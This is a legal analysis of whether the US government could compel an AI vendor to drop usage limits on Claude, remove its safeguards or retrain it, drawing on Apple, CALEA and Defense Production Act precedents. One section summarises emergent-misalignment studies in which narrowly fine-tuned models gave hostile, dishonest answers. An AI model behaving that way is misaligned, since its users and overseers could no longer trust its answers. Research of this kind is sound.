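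Apple did not have such software and estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write it. It called the result a deliberately weakened operating system that would endanger other customers. The phone would run the software only if Apple signed it with its cryptographic key, so the FBI could not bypass Apple by writing the program itself. Of the six episodes, this one is the most similar to an order to switch off an AI model's real-time safeguards, because the phone's protections were software that limited what the person holding it could do. An AI vendor might have less work to do if its safeguards run separately from the model and its engineers can disconnect them.

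The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that allows federal courts to issue orders "necessary or appropriate" in support of their jurisdiction and consistent with the principles of law. Pym had signed the order before hearing from Apple, and she never ruled on the company's objections. The day before the March hearing, the government asked to postpone it. A week later, the government reported that it had got into the phone with outside help and withdrew its request for the order.

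The most fully reasoned decision came in a Brooklyn drug case. In October 2015, prosecutors asked for an order requiring Apple to bypass the passcode on a suspect's iPhone. The phone ran an older operating system, so Apple could extract its data without writing new software, as it had done for investigators in many earlier cases. Magistrate Judge James Orenstein still denied the request on February 29, 2016.

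Orenstein accepted that the order would support the court's jurisdiction, since the court had issued a warrant to search the phone. His main objection was that the order would not be consistent with the principles of law. Prosecutors argued that the Act let courts order anything Congress had not prohibited. Orenstein thought this reading would turn a law for filling small gaps into a way for the executive to get from judges what it had failed to get from legislators. Congress had passed detailed rules on how communications companies must help investigators, but it had not put this duty on companies like Apple, and it had debated wider duties without enacting them. Rozenshtein quotes Orenstein as saying that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

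Orenstein also explained why he would have refused the order even if the Act had allowed it. The leading precedent was a 1977 case in which the Supreme Court let the FBI require New York Telephone to help install a device that recorded the numbers a suspect dialed. The telephone company was a regulated utility whose own lines the suspects were using, and it already used such devices for its own purposes, such as checking bills. Apple had no comparable connection to the Brooklyn crime, and unlocking customers' phones was not part of its business. Orenstein counted both the engineers' time and the conflict with Apple's promises of security as part of the burden on the company. He also doubted that the government had shown it needed Apple's help. Prosecutors appealed, but dropped the case in April when someone gave them the passcode.

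Rozenshtein considers these cases the nearest analogy to an order to retrain Claude, but he notes that the DPA expressly gives the president power to compel companies, while the All Writs Act gives the government no independent power to compel production. Orenstein's main objection would therefore have less force against a DPA order. It would still matter if the government demanded more than the supply and distribution of things, because a court could again ask whether Congress had granted that power.

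Some of Orenstein's other reasoning would carry over more easily. A vendor could use it to argue that the burden of an order includes undermining its promises to customers, and that being technically able to do something does not make it part of the company's business. The government could answer that the DPA contains no such balancing test, and that a military supplier is more closely connected to its customer's needs than Apple was to a drug dealer's phone. It could also cite Pym's order as a sign that some judges would compel a company to write software under an even vaguer law. But Pym issued that order before hearing from Apple, so it carries little weight, and Orenstein's decision does not bind other courts either.

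### Two laws that deal expressly with design

Orenstein relied in part on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA). As telephone companies moved to digital switching and added features such as call forwarding, the FBI feared it would lose the ability to wiretap. Congress responded with CALEA, which required telecommunications carriers to ensure that their equipment and services could isolate a particular customer's communications and deliver them to the authorities under a court order. Many carriers had to modify their existing networks or buy new equipment to comply.

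CALEA is still in force. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended it to broadband access and to internet calling services that connect with the telephone network, and a federal appeals court upheld the extension in 2006. The government can cite CALEA as evidence that the United States can impose technical requirements on a whole industry for public safety, even if companies would prefer to design their products differently.

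But Congress imposed the duty expressly and limited it. Law enforcement agencies may not require a specific design or prohibit a carrier from adopting a particular service or feature. A carrier need not decrypt a customer's communications unless it provided the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. Congress also authorized $500 million to compensate carriers for modifying equipment they had installed by the start of 1995. An AI vendor would point out that section 101(a) of the DPA neither states a duty to change a design nor defines how far such a duty would go.

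This argument is good but easy to overstate. CALEA shows how Congress writes a design mandate when it intends one, but it does not prove that the broader words of an earlier law can never support one. In 1994 the DPA's definition of national defense did not cover ordinary police work, so Congress would have needed a new law whatever section 101(a) meant. Congress was not responding to a failed attempt to use the DPA for wiretapping.

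British ministers have a more direct power over protections in software. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a communications company a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with authorized surveillance. The notice may include duties to remove encryption that the company itself has applied. A judicial commissioner, usually a retired senior judge, must approve the notice first.

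Britain gave Apple such a notice over encrypted cloud backups in January 2025, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*. The notice reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple offers a setting called Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the encryption keys for most stored data on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read that data even if it receives a warrant. In February, Apple withdrew the setting from Britain but kept it available elsewhere. It then challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance.

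The Trump administration objected to the notice on behalf of American users. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Britain then issued a second notice, in September 2025 according to the Financial Times, which was reportedly limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case in October because circumstances had changed, according to the timeline in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* by Privacy International, a campaign group that is also challenging the notices. Apple brought a new case in July 2026.

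For almost two years the British government refused to confirm that any notice existed. On November 19, 2026, the three tribunal members who heard the case confirmed in a judgment that Apple had received one (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether it is lawful. The parties expect a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027. New users in Britain still cannot turn on Advanced Data Protection. Existing users will have to turn it off, but Apple had not announced a deadline as of November 21, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a summary from the anoni.net community.

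Apple argues, among other things, that the British Act does not allow the government to regulate the security services a company offers its customers. An AI vendor would have an easier time making that argument about the DPA, because the British Act mentions removing encryption, while the DPA does not mention safeguards at all. However, a government can achieve a lot before any court rules. Millions of people in Britain have lost access to a security feature, although the government still has not obtained everything it wanted.

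The two sides also describe the demand differently. Privacy campaigners call it an order to weaken a secure product. A government spokesperson quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) said that Apple had been helping the police and intelligence agencies for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". In a similar dispute over an AI model, the vendor would probably say it was being ordered to make a new and less safe product, and the government would probably say it was asking for the existing service without an obstacle the vendor had added.

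How well either description fits may depend on what else the company sells. Apple already had a version of its backup service for which it holds the keys, so it could withdraw the stronger protection without building anything. Martin writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied in this way. Similarly, if an AI vendor supplies one customer with a model under looser safeguards, the government could ask for that version and plausibly call it an existing product. A vendor whose models all have the restriction could more easily say that it does not make what the government is asking for. But a vendor in the United States might not be able to withdraw from the market, since the acceptance power is meant to stop companies from refusing to supply.

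### What the six cases leave undecided

No court in these six cases upheld a DPA order that made a company remove a safety feature against its will. Of the companies that received DPA orders, Thompson was the most clearly unwilling, and it complied. Apple fought to keep its security features, but those disputes arose under other laws, and the American cases ended before an appeals court could rule. In a dispute over an AI model's safety restrictions, the government and the vendor would therefore both have to argue by analogy.

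| Case | Legal power | What the government demanded | Did the company already make it? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills, 1952 | The president's constitutional powers; he did not use the DPA | Control of the mills | Yes | The Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful |
| Agent Orange, 1960s | DPA | Herbicide made to a government formula | Thompson had made the ingredients, but its lawyer said it had stopped | Thompson complied; in 1996 the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse the companies |
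| GM ventilators, 2020 | DPA | Acceptance and priority for ventilator orders | No, but it was already preparing to | GM delivered 30,000 and did not sue |
| Locked iPhones, 2015–16 | All Writs Act | Help bypassing passcodes, including new software in the California case | Not the new software; Apple could already unlock the Brooklyn phone | One judge refused; the government withdrew both requests after getting in by other means |
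| Telephone networks, since 1994 | CALEA | Networks that can carry out wiretaps | Carriers ran networks, but many had to modify them | The law remains in force, with limits on design demands |
| Encrypted backups in Britain, since 2025 | Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Continued ability to read users' backups, according to reports | Yes for ordinary backups; no for those with keys only on users' devices | Apple withdrew the feature in Britain; the tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful |

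## Supplying the same model without the vendor's usage limits

An order to supply Claude without the two contractual limits would have required much less work from Anthropic than earlier orders required from Thompson or General Motors, because Anthropic would only have had to accept a different contract.

The demand is still legally awkward because Congress wrote the DPA mainly for physical goods. When the Army buys a truck, it owns the truck, and the manufacturer can't control where soldiers drive it. An AI vendor usually keeps ownership of its model and sells permission to use it. The contract therefore determines part of what the customer gets, and an order to change it would require the vendor to sell broader permission.

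The government's argument would run roughly as follows:

1. Claude without the two limits has the same weights and capabilities as Claude with them.
2. An order to drop the limits therefore changes only the terms of sale.
3. The president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defense, and those conditions can include the terms of sale.
4. The order is therefore lawful.

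A vendor would answer:

1. The usage limits are part of the service it sells.
2. It does not sell the service to anyone without them.
3. The Act does not clearly authorize an order for something a company does not supply.
4. The vendor may therefore refuse.

Rozenshtein set out both positions the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. He thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government. But he quoted Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, who thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk".

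### Whether new terms make a new product

The government is right that deleting a contract term does not change the model's weights. The two sides disagree about whether the product includes anything besides the model.

A drug with a restricted label raises a similar problem. Suppose a company has tested a medicine only on adults and labels it for adults only. American doctors may generally still prescribe it to children, and few people would say that those children received a different drug. But the label also shows which uses the company will vouch for, so an order to relabel the drug for children would make the company vouch for a use it had not tested.

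Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons is similar, since he thought current models were not reliable enough for the job. However, the Pentagon was asking for permission to use Claude in any lawful way, not for a promise that Claude would work. The comparison helps even less with surveillance, where Amodei was mainly worried about what the law allows rather than how well the model would perform.

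Anthropic's conduct also supports the government's argument. Its general usage policy prohibits using Claude to develop or design weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which also mentions reports that US forces used Claude when they seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The Pentagon's terms were already looser than the commercial ones, and Anthropic offered to loosen them further during the negotiations. Because Anthropic varies its usage limits by customer, it seems to treat them as contract terms rather than parts of the product.

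Anthropic could reply that it never gave up the two remaining limits. Its refusal is a good reason to think they mattered to the company, but it does not make them part of the product. A seller can refuse to change a term of sale without that term becoming part of what it sells. The law firm Jones Walker argues that contractual language on its own often fails to constrain behavior under pressure, while safety built into a system does constrain it. The firm was not defending the Pentagon, but its distinction makes it harder to describe a usage policy as part of how Claude works.

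The government has the better argument that a model supplied without the vendor's usage limits is the same product, at least for Claude Gov, which had no blocking safeguards to remove.

### The right to insist on regular terms

Even if the government showed that the usage limits are only terms of sale, the Commerce Department's ordinary rules would still give the vendor a plausible ground for refusal. They let a supplier reject a rated order when the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". If the limits are part of the service, the vendor can plausibly say that the order is for a service it does not perform.

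A usage policy might not count as a term of sale. But the rule mentions payment separately, so "terms of sale" should cover more than money. Software contracts commonly limit what a buyer may do, and a court could reasonably treat those limits as terms of sale.

The vendor would also have to show that the terms were "regularly established". This would be easiest for a published policy that the company applies to everyone. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was a negotiated exception to its commercial policy, and the government could argue that terms the company kept revising were not regular. Anthropic's best answer would be that the two disputed limits had stayed in place throughout. According to a summary by the Foundation for American Innovation, the policy analyst Dean Ball emphasized that the Pentagon had signed a contract containing both limits. That helps show that the limits were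 established, but not that the government must accept them in every later contract.

A vendor can use these grounds only if it does not discriminate among customers. It could not cite a ban on autonomous weapons to refuse the Pentagon while selling the same model to another military without that ban. A company that wants to rely on its usage policy should be able to show that it refuses other customers for the same reasons.

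The protection also has a large gap, because the list of grounds for refusing an order in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) opens with "Unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The Commerce Department could apparently tell a vendor to accept a particular order despite its usual terms, without amending the rule. In the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), Bullock noted that the government might try to overrule a refusal. A determined administration could probably do this quickly, since the commerce secretary answers to the president.

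Other departments have already given suppliers less room to refuse. In the Code of Federal Regulations, the Agriculture and Transportation Departments' rules let a supplier refuse an order for a service "not capable of being performed", while Commerce's rule lets it refuse an order for a service "not performed". Under the narrower wording, Anthropic could hardly claim that it was incapable of supplying Claude without two contract terms. It would have to argue that the model was an "item not supplied", an exception that all three departments have. The difference suggests that the government regards Commerce's broader exception as a policy choice rather than a requirement of the Act.

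If Commerce directed the vendor to accept the order, it would take away only a right to refuse that Commerce itself had granted. The vendor would then have to argue that the statute does not authorize the order, since Commerce cannot give the government a power that Congress left out of the Act.

The ban on worse terms for rated orders would not help the government much either. Anthropic already let the Pentagon do things with Claude that commercial customers could not, so the government would struggle to show that it was being treated worse. Its claim would be much stronger if Anthropic had sold a comparable service to someone else without the two limits.

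For allocation orders, the ban may even favor the vendor, because the rule in the eCFR compares a supplier's terms with its own earlier ones. Anthropic's earlier terms included both limits, so keeping them would comply. The rule seems to have been written on the assumption that a company would keep supplying goods on its existing terms after an allocation. The government could answer that the rule restricts suppliers and does not stop Commerce from writing new terms into the order. That may be correct, but Commerce would still need authority from Congress to write them.

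### What "upon such conditions" allows

The government would look to the allocation power for authority to make a vendor supply the same model without its usage limits. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021) describes that power's language as "broad, if not breathtaking". Because the government has hardly used the power since the Korean War, officials and companies have had no occasion to test what "conditions" means in the provision. Baker recommended that officials ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel for its view and that Congress give more guidance.

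The Second War Powers Act of 1942 offers some help, because it contained almost the same phrase and Baker traces the DPA to statutes from the Second World War. As the trial court quoted it in *L. P. Steuart & Bro., Inc. v. Bowles*, the act let the president allocate materials and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions and to such extent" as he considered necessary or appropriate. He could do so only when satisfied that defense needs would cause a shortage.

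The Supreme Court interpreted that power in a May 1944 opinion, available on FindLaw. The government was rationing fuel oil in the eastern states, and dealers could deliver it to consumers only in exchange for coupons. Steuart, a dealer in Washington, D.C., had delivered oil without collecting coupons, about 328,000 gallons according to the rationing agency and about 181,000 according to Steuart. The agency barred the company from receiving oil for resale for almost all of 1944, unless it met certain requirements that would let it serve its old customers.

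Steuart argued that this was a punishment and that a power to "allocate" did not include a power to punish. The Court disagreed, with one justice dissenting. Justice William Douglas wrote for the majority that rationing was meant to share limited supplies fairly, and that a dealer who ignored the quotas could wreck the system. The government could therefore send the oil through more reliable dealers. But he added that "quite different considerations" would arise if it had cut a dealer's supply for reasons "not relevant to allocation or efficient distribution".

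*Steuart* is probably the vendor's best precedent on the meaning of "allocate". The coupons and record-keeping in that case were conditions on how oil reached consumers. The Pentagon, by contrast, already had Claude and wanted to use it for two more purposes. It did not complain that the wrong people were getting the model or that Anthropic was distributing it wastefully.

The case also gives the government some support, because the Court upheld an order that Congress had not expressly mentioned, reasoning that the allocation power would otherwise have been "feeble". The government could also argue that allocation is no longer only about scarcity, since Congress kept the language about conditions when it wrote the DPA in 1950 but left the requirement of a shortage out of the main grant of power. The more natural explanation is that Congress changed when the president may allocate without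 changing what allocating means. *Steuart* does not settle the matter, because the Court did not decide whether an order unrelated to distribution would be valid.

On this reading, the president could override only those terms of a vendor's contract that get in the way of distribution. Suppose the government needs to distribute scarce engineering software to several shipyards through one contractor, but the contractor's license does not allow it to pass copies on. Lifting that ban would be a condition of distributing the software, because the shipyards could not get it otherwise. But the president could not override a ban on using the software to design a certain weapon, since the shipyards could all receive their copies with that ban in place.

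Commerce's rules fit this reading fairly well. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the department must prepare a plan before it allocates anything, listing what it will allocate, from which sources, in what quantities or percentages, and for how long. It must also assess the effect on the civilian market. It must spread its orders fairly among suppliers and may not make one company give up a disproportionate share of its civilian business. It would be hard to write such a plan for deleting two clauses from one company's contract, since there is no quantity to divide.

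The provision on directives, the broadest kind of allocation order, is more useful to the government. A directive can require a company to "divert the use of materials, services, or facilities from one purpose to another". The Pentagon could describe its demand as diverting Claude from permitted purposes to prohibited ones. But the rule's other examples, which are stopping or reducing production and prohibiting the use of selected resources, suggest that "divert" refers to moving limited resources to more urgent work.

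The government could also try to show a shortage. Ball noted that Claude was the only leading AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. If the Pentagon had needed more capacity there than Anthropic would sell it, that would have supported an allocation order. But the Pentagon already had access to Claude and lacked only permission for two uses. When Congress refers to a shortage, it doesn't usually mean that one seller's terms restrict how its product is used.

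### A new contract under the acceptance power

The government might do better to write a new contract that permits all lawful uses and order Anthropic to accept it, rather than rely on its allocation power. Its power to require acceptance of contracts does not depend on the word "allocate", and Anthropic was clearly able to perform such a contract.

If the president only gave priority to the existing agreement, Anthropic could comply and keep both limits, because the contract contained them. The Pentagon would need a new agreement, and Baker found it unclear whether the Act lets the government impose one. He pointed out that the Act refers to performance "under" contracts, which suggests that a contract already exists, but later refers to requiring "acceptance", which suggests that there may not be one yet.

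The statute's wording slightly favors the vendor. Under the U.S. Code, the president may require acceptance and performance of defense orders "in preference to other contracts or orders". This phrase gives defense orders priority but does little to define what they may contain. If the president could write every term of a compelled contract, he could presumably set the price too, but Baker concluded that nothing in the Act requires companies to accept less than fair market value. The government could reply that Congress expressly restricted control over prices but not over usage terms. Neither inference is very strong, because Congress may never have considered a seller that wanted to control how the military used its product.

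Past practice does not settle the question either. Baker reported that the Pentagon was using its priority authority about 300,000 times a year, but most of those uses are little help in judging imposed contract terms. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service, and he did not expect it to win such a case. His historical claim is fair for usage policies, but the government dictated other important terms in the Agent Orange contracts, including the product's specifications. A court could treat those contracts as evidence of a broader power, although nobody challenged them on this ground.

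### How strong each side is

Some defenses of the government's position do not depend on the wording of the Act. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the government's threat as a refusal to recognize any company's right to a usage policy that overrides the state's judgment of what is lawful. But Anthropic was declining to sell its product for two uses that might be lawful, not claiming the right to decide what was lawful. Companies may normally decline such sales unless a statute requires otherwise, so the government would still have to find that requirement in the DPA.

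Little legal argument for the government has been published, partly because the Pentagon never issued an order that it had to defend. *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes parts of Rozenshtein's article and asks readers to suggest credible contrary views. Rozenshtein is among the commentators more sympathetic to the government on this demand, and he describes only a slight tilt in its favor.

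His analysis depends heavily on whether Claude without the limits is a new product. The government's third premise, that the president's "conditions" can include the terms on which a buyer uses what it receives, seems more important. Even if Claude without the limits is the same product, the government still needs a power to rewrite the contract. If Congress did grant that power, Anthropic could not avoid it by choosing to sell Claude only with the limits.

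On that premise, the vendor seems to have the somewhat stronger argument. The history of "allocate", the structure of Commerce's rules and the stated purpose of the acceptance power all suggest that these powers are for controlling who gets supplies and in what order. The vendor could add that courts want clear words from Congress before they find very large powers in a statute. The government's best answer is that Congress chose exceptionally broad words and left the president to judge what national defense requires. A judge who read those words as broadly as their literal meaning allows could rule for the government without much difficulty.

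The strength of the government's case could also depend heavily on the circumstances. In February 2026 the Pentagon had other vendors, Anthropic was offering to help it switch, and the department denied wanting one of the two uses. The government would have a much stronger case during a major war if only one model could do an urgent job and its vendor's terms prohibited that job.

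## Switching off safeguards, retraining the model or handing over its weights

An order to switch off real-time safeguards or retrain the model would change the vendor's technology, whereas deleting a contract term would not. An order to hand over the weights would let the government change the technology without the vendor's help. The vendor could object to any of these orders on the ground that the government is demanding something the vendor does not make, and that objection would be stronger than in a dispute over a usage policy.

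Nobody has settled whether the DPA allows such demands. Baker wrote that if Congress wants companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", and that Congress should deal with liability and risk at the same time.

### Switching off real-time safeguards

Real-time safeguards are separate from the model's weights, so removing them modifies the existing product rather than creating a new one. How big a change this is depends on what else the vendor sells.

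Anthropic would have a fairly weak case, because Claude Gov already runs without any safeguard that can block the model. The Pentagon could point to this if it wanted the commercial model without such safeguards. Anthropic could reply that it gave the commercial version three layers of protection, and that a filter may stop harmful requests that the model's training does not. That is a good reason to keep the filter, but it does not show that the service would be a different product without it.

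A vendor that has never offered its model without safeguards would be better placed to resist an order to remove them. The question could also matter more to a vendor that uses technology to restrict its customers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's designation. According to Lee and colleagues, it built protections similar to Anthropic's two limits into its technical architecture instead of seeking contractual prohibitions. Deleting a contract clause would not remove such protections, so the Pentagon would have to order a change to the service, much as the FBI wanted Apple to change the iPhone's software.

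Even then, a court might see the order as a request for a variant of an existing product, like a truck without its speed limiter. The vendor would have to do some engineering, but it would not have to invent anything. Its stronger objection would be that the Act does not let the government dictate the terms of a compelled contract.

### Whether a retrained model is a new product

Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the vendor's existing model does when supplied without contractual limits. Lee and colleagues argue that removing a model's safety training produces "a fundamentally different system" that behaves unpredictably in high-stakes settings. The government would presumably respond that it wanted the same model without a few of its refusals.

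The vendor could point out that Anthropic has to replace a Claude model completely to change it, and that the Pentagon tests each replacement before using it. This is only modest evidence, since a careful customer might also test a minor software update.

Lee and colleagues describe Claude Gov as a version of Claude that Anthropic fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of selected examples) for national security work, with fewer restrictions than the civilian model. This helps the government's case, because Anthropic could hardly claim that adapting a model for the government is a service it does not perform. If Claude Gov restricts the two disputed uses, Anthropic could still say that it has never trained a model to drop those restrictions.

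A court would probably want to know how much of the model's other behavior would change if the developer removed one trained-in restriction. The government's description is reasonable if the developer can leave everything else as it was, but if the change spreads to other behavior, the result looks more like a new product.

### What narrow retraining does to the rest of a model

Further training adjusts many of the numbers that determine everything a model does, so training aimed at one kind of request can also change its answers to others.

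In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on several thousand examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. When they asked the fine-tuned model selected questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

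*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights Meta has published. The researchers fine-tuned it on risky financial data and then measured its behavior more generally. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 percent, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on MASK, an honesty test, fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

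The same researchers then tried to repair the damage by steering the model toward honesty, which means adjusting its internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. One version of the technique raised the model's honesty score to 79.4 percent and another raised it to 74.6 percent, both higher than before the fine-tuning. But 24.2 percent of its answers were still misaligned with the first version, and 20.8 percent with the second.

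Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well and stay better behaved elsewhere, but found no strong example. The misalignment varied across questions, and a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well it would score on particular questions afterward. A developer might therefore be able to anticipate some side effects, even if it could not prevent them.

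None of these experiments reproduces what the Pentagon might order. Betley's team and the Llama researchers deliberately trained models on bad examples, such as flawed code and risky financial data, whereas an order to retrain Claude might call for examples of competent work on a lawful military task. That difference probably matters, because the broad misbehavior did not appear when Betley's team used similar insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class. Claude Gov is also some evidence that a developer can loosen some restrictions without ruining a model, since Hegseth still praised Claude's capabilities when he issued his ultimatum.

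Fine-tuning in one narrow area left about two-fifths of the Llama model's answers misaligned. This undermines the claim that removing a restriction would be a minor modification, because a small request can produce a large change. However, the evidence does not show that retraining always produces a fundamentally different system, as Lee and colleagues suggest. Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic could be confident about the result until someone had trained the new model and tested it widely.

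This would also make the order hard to write. The Pentagon would have to specify how the new model should behave on everything besides the two disputed uses, and how much unintended change it would accept. If it left those choices to Anthropic's researchers, it would be ordering a research project with an uncertain outcome, which is hard to describe as an existing product.

### The "critical technology item" argument

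The government's best textual argument for ordering retraining seems to be one that applies even if the result is a new product. Rozenshtein draws it from the Act's definitions. In the U.S. Code, "services" include effort needed for the "development" of a critical technology item, so retraining Claude could count as a service if the president designated large language models as a critical technology. The president may allocate services on conditions he considers necessary, so he could then allocate Anthropic's development work to the Pentagon and set the conditions.

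The word "development" gives this argument some support, because developing something usually means making what does not yet exist. If the power covered only finished products, the word would add little. The government might not need the designation, since the definition also covers the development of industrial resources and work on other defense programs.

However, the definition only covers what the president may allocate, not what allocating a service allows him to do. If a firm writes software to order, its customers compete for its engineers' time, and the president could plausibly make it work on the Pentagon's project first. That does not mean he could make a company with its own products design a different one. Anthropic mainly develops models of its own choosing and sells access to them. Claude Gov is a less clear case because Anthropic made it for national security customers, but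 Anthropic still decided how to train it.

The government could also use the acceptance power to order Anthropic to accept a contract for retraining. It would cite the Department of Homeland Security's broad view of that power, but courts would give that view less weight now than they once did. For about 40 years, they deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, until the Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024.

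*Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (Ward, 2025) applied this change to the DPA. Ward, who heads a Pentagon division that deals with the defense industrial base, concluded that litigation is now probably the only way to learn whether Commerce's rules interpret the Act correctly. Ward also cited the law professor Kristen Eichensehr, who sees reasons for courts to keep giving weight to the executive's views on foreign relations and national security. An agency's reading of the DPA might therefore still influence a judge but would not settle the question.

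### The major questions doctrine and the tariff decision

A vendor would probably also argue that the government is asking a court to read too broad a power into a definition. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear language from Congress before concluding that a statute grants a power of vast economic or political significance.

The Supreme Court developed the doctrine mostly in cases where an agency claimed a very large power under a generally worded law. In 2022 it held that a law on "safe and healthful working conditions" did not authorize a vaccine mandate covering 84 million Americans. Later that year it held that a power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" did not let the Environmental Protection Agency force a nationwide shift away from coal. In 2023 it held that a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not allow the cancellation of $430 billion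 in loans. In each case the wording, read literally, might have covered the claimed power, but the context made the Court skeptical. A vendor would likewise argue that, even if the word "development" in the Defense Production Act could literally cover the government's demand, the context gives reason to doubt that it does.

The newest case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided four days before Hegseth's ultimatum. President Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country under the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The act lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs, and no earlier president had used it to impose them. The Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

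Rozenshtein wrote that the Court had used the major questions doctrine to strike down the tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on it. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary methods of interpretation were enough. The passages on the doctrine are therefore not binding precedent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) explains.

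A post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) counts four opinions that embrace the doctrine in different ways. The fourth is presumably Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent. He applied the doctrine's usual factors and concluded that Congress had clearly authorized the tariffs. More justices accept the doctrine than used it against the president in this case.

An order to retrain Claude would be a less obvious major question than the tariffs. The government pointed to projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion. Ward inferred from earlier cases that a $50 billion program might be enough to trigger the major questions doctrine, while conceding that a dollar threshold is a major oversimplification. Changing one company's model would probably cost far less, so the vendor would have to argue that the court should consider the whole power the government is claiming. A power to make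 any company redesign any product for national defense would be enormous, even if one use of it cost little. Roberts reasoned somewhat like this when he stressed that Trump's reading of IEEPA would allow tariffs of any size, on any product, for any length of time.

The DPA's history would also help the government. The doctrine is strongest against a power that an agency has suddenly discovered in an old law, and the Pentagon uses its priority power every day. Kavanaugh pointed to a 2022 case in which the Court upheld a vaccine requirement for health care workers under a general power over safety in health facilities. The Court noted that the government regularly required such workers to take safety precautions. The Pentagon could say that it regularly sets specifications for what it buys. The vendor would reply that setting a specification for a willing seller is different from forcing a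 design on an unwilling one, which the government has seldom done.

Rozenshtein argues in the government's favor that the DPA is openly a law for directing the economy, so Congress clearly authorized some compulsion. But he says an order becomes harder to defend under the doctrine the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products.

Both sides could also use the part of *Learning Resources* that all six justices in the majority joined. The Court distinguished a 1976 decision that had upheld import license fees under a different trade law, which let the president take such action as he "deems necessary" to adjust imports. The Court considered that law clearer and more specific than IEEPA. Section 101(a) of the DPA gives the president similar discretion, which could help the government. But the trade law also mentioned duties elsewhere in its text, while the DPA does not mention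 changing a product's design. The Court also interpreted "regulate" by the words around it. A vendor could argue for reading "allocate" the same way, since it appears beside a power to decide whose orders come first.

### Whether the doctrine applies to national defense

Kavanaugh also argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs laws. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined him, and the administration had made a similar argument. Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had never applied the doctrine to such a law, and that Congress deliberately gives presidents wide discretion in foreign affairs. He relied partly on a 2024 article by the law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, who argued that the doctrine probably has less force in that area. In a 2025 opinion, he had described the exception more broadly, as covering "national security or foreign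 policy contexts".

The broader description seems to cover the DPA, whose purpose is national defense. But much of Kavanaugh's reasoning in the tariff case was about dealings with other countries. He emphasized that the tariffs did not apply to goods produced in America, and several of the precedents he quoted distinguish between foreign and domestic affairs. An order to an American company about an American product is much more domestic than a tariff, especially if one of the disputed uses is surveillance of Americans. Kavanaugh also said that most national security measures have significant effects at home, so he might not consider this a problem.

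Roberts rejected the exception for tariffs, but on fairly narrow grounds. The Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose tariffs in peacetime, and he did not expect Congress to give that power away in vague language. He accepted that Congress may want the president to have flexibility in many national security matters.

Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, draws a test from Gorsuch's separate opinion. The test is whether the president would have any constitutional power of his own over the subject if the statute did not authorize the action. He would have none over tariffs. Del Terzo thinks the president's role as commander in chief might give him some power over exports of technology with clear military uses, and the major questions doctrine would then be weaker. Barrett treats the doctrine as part of reading a law in context,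 so her vote would be harder to predict.

The government could say that the commander in chief decides how the armed forces use an AI model. Anthropic would answer that an order to retrain the model dictates what a private company must produce, and that *Youngstown* held that the president had no power of his own to seize private industry, even during the Korean War. Anthropic seems to have the better argument, because the Pentagon may decide how to use what it lawfully has, but this order would require Anthropic to do the retraining.

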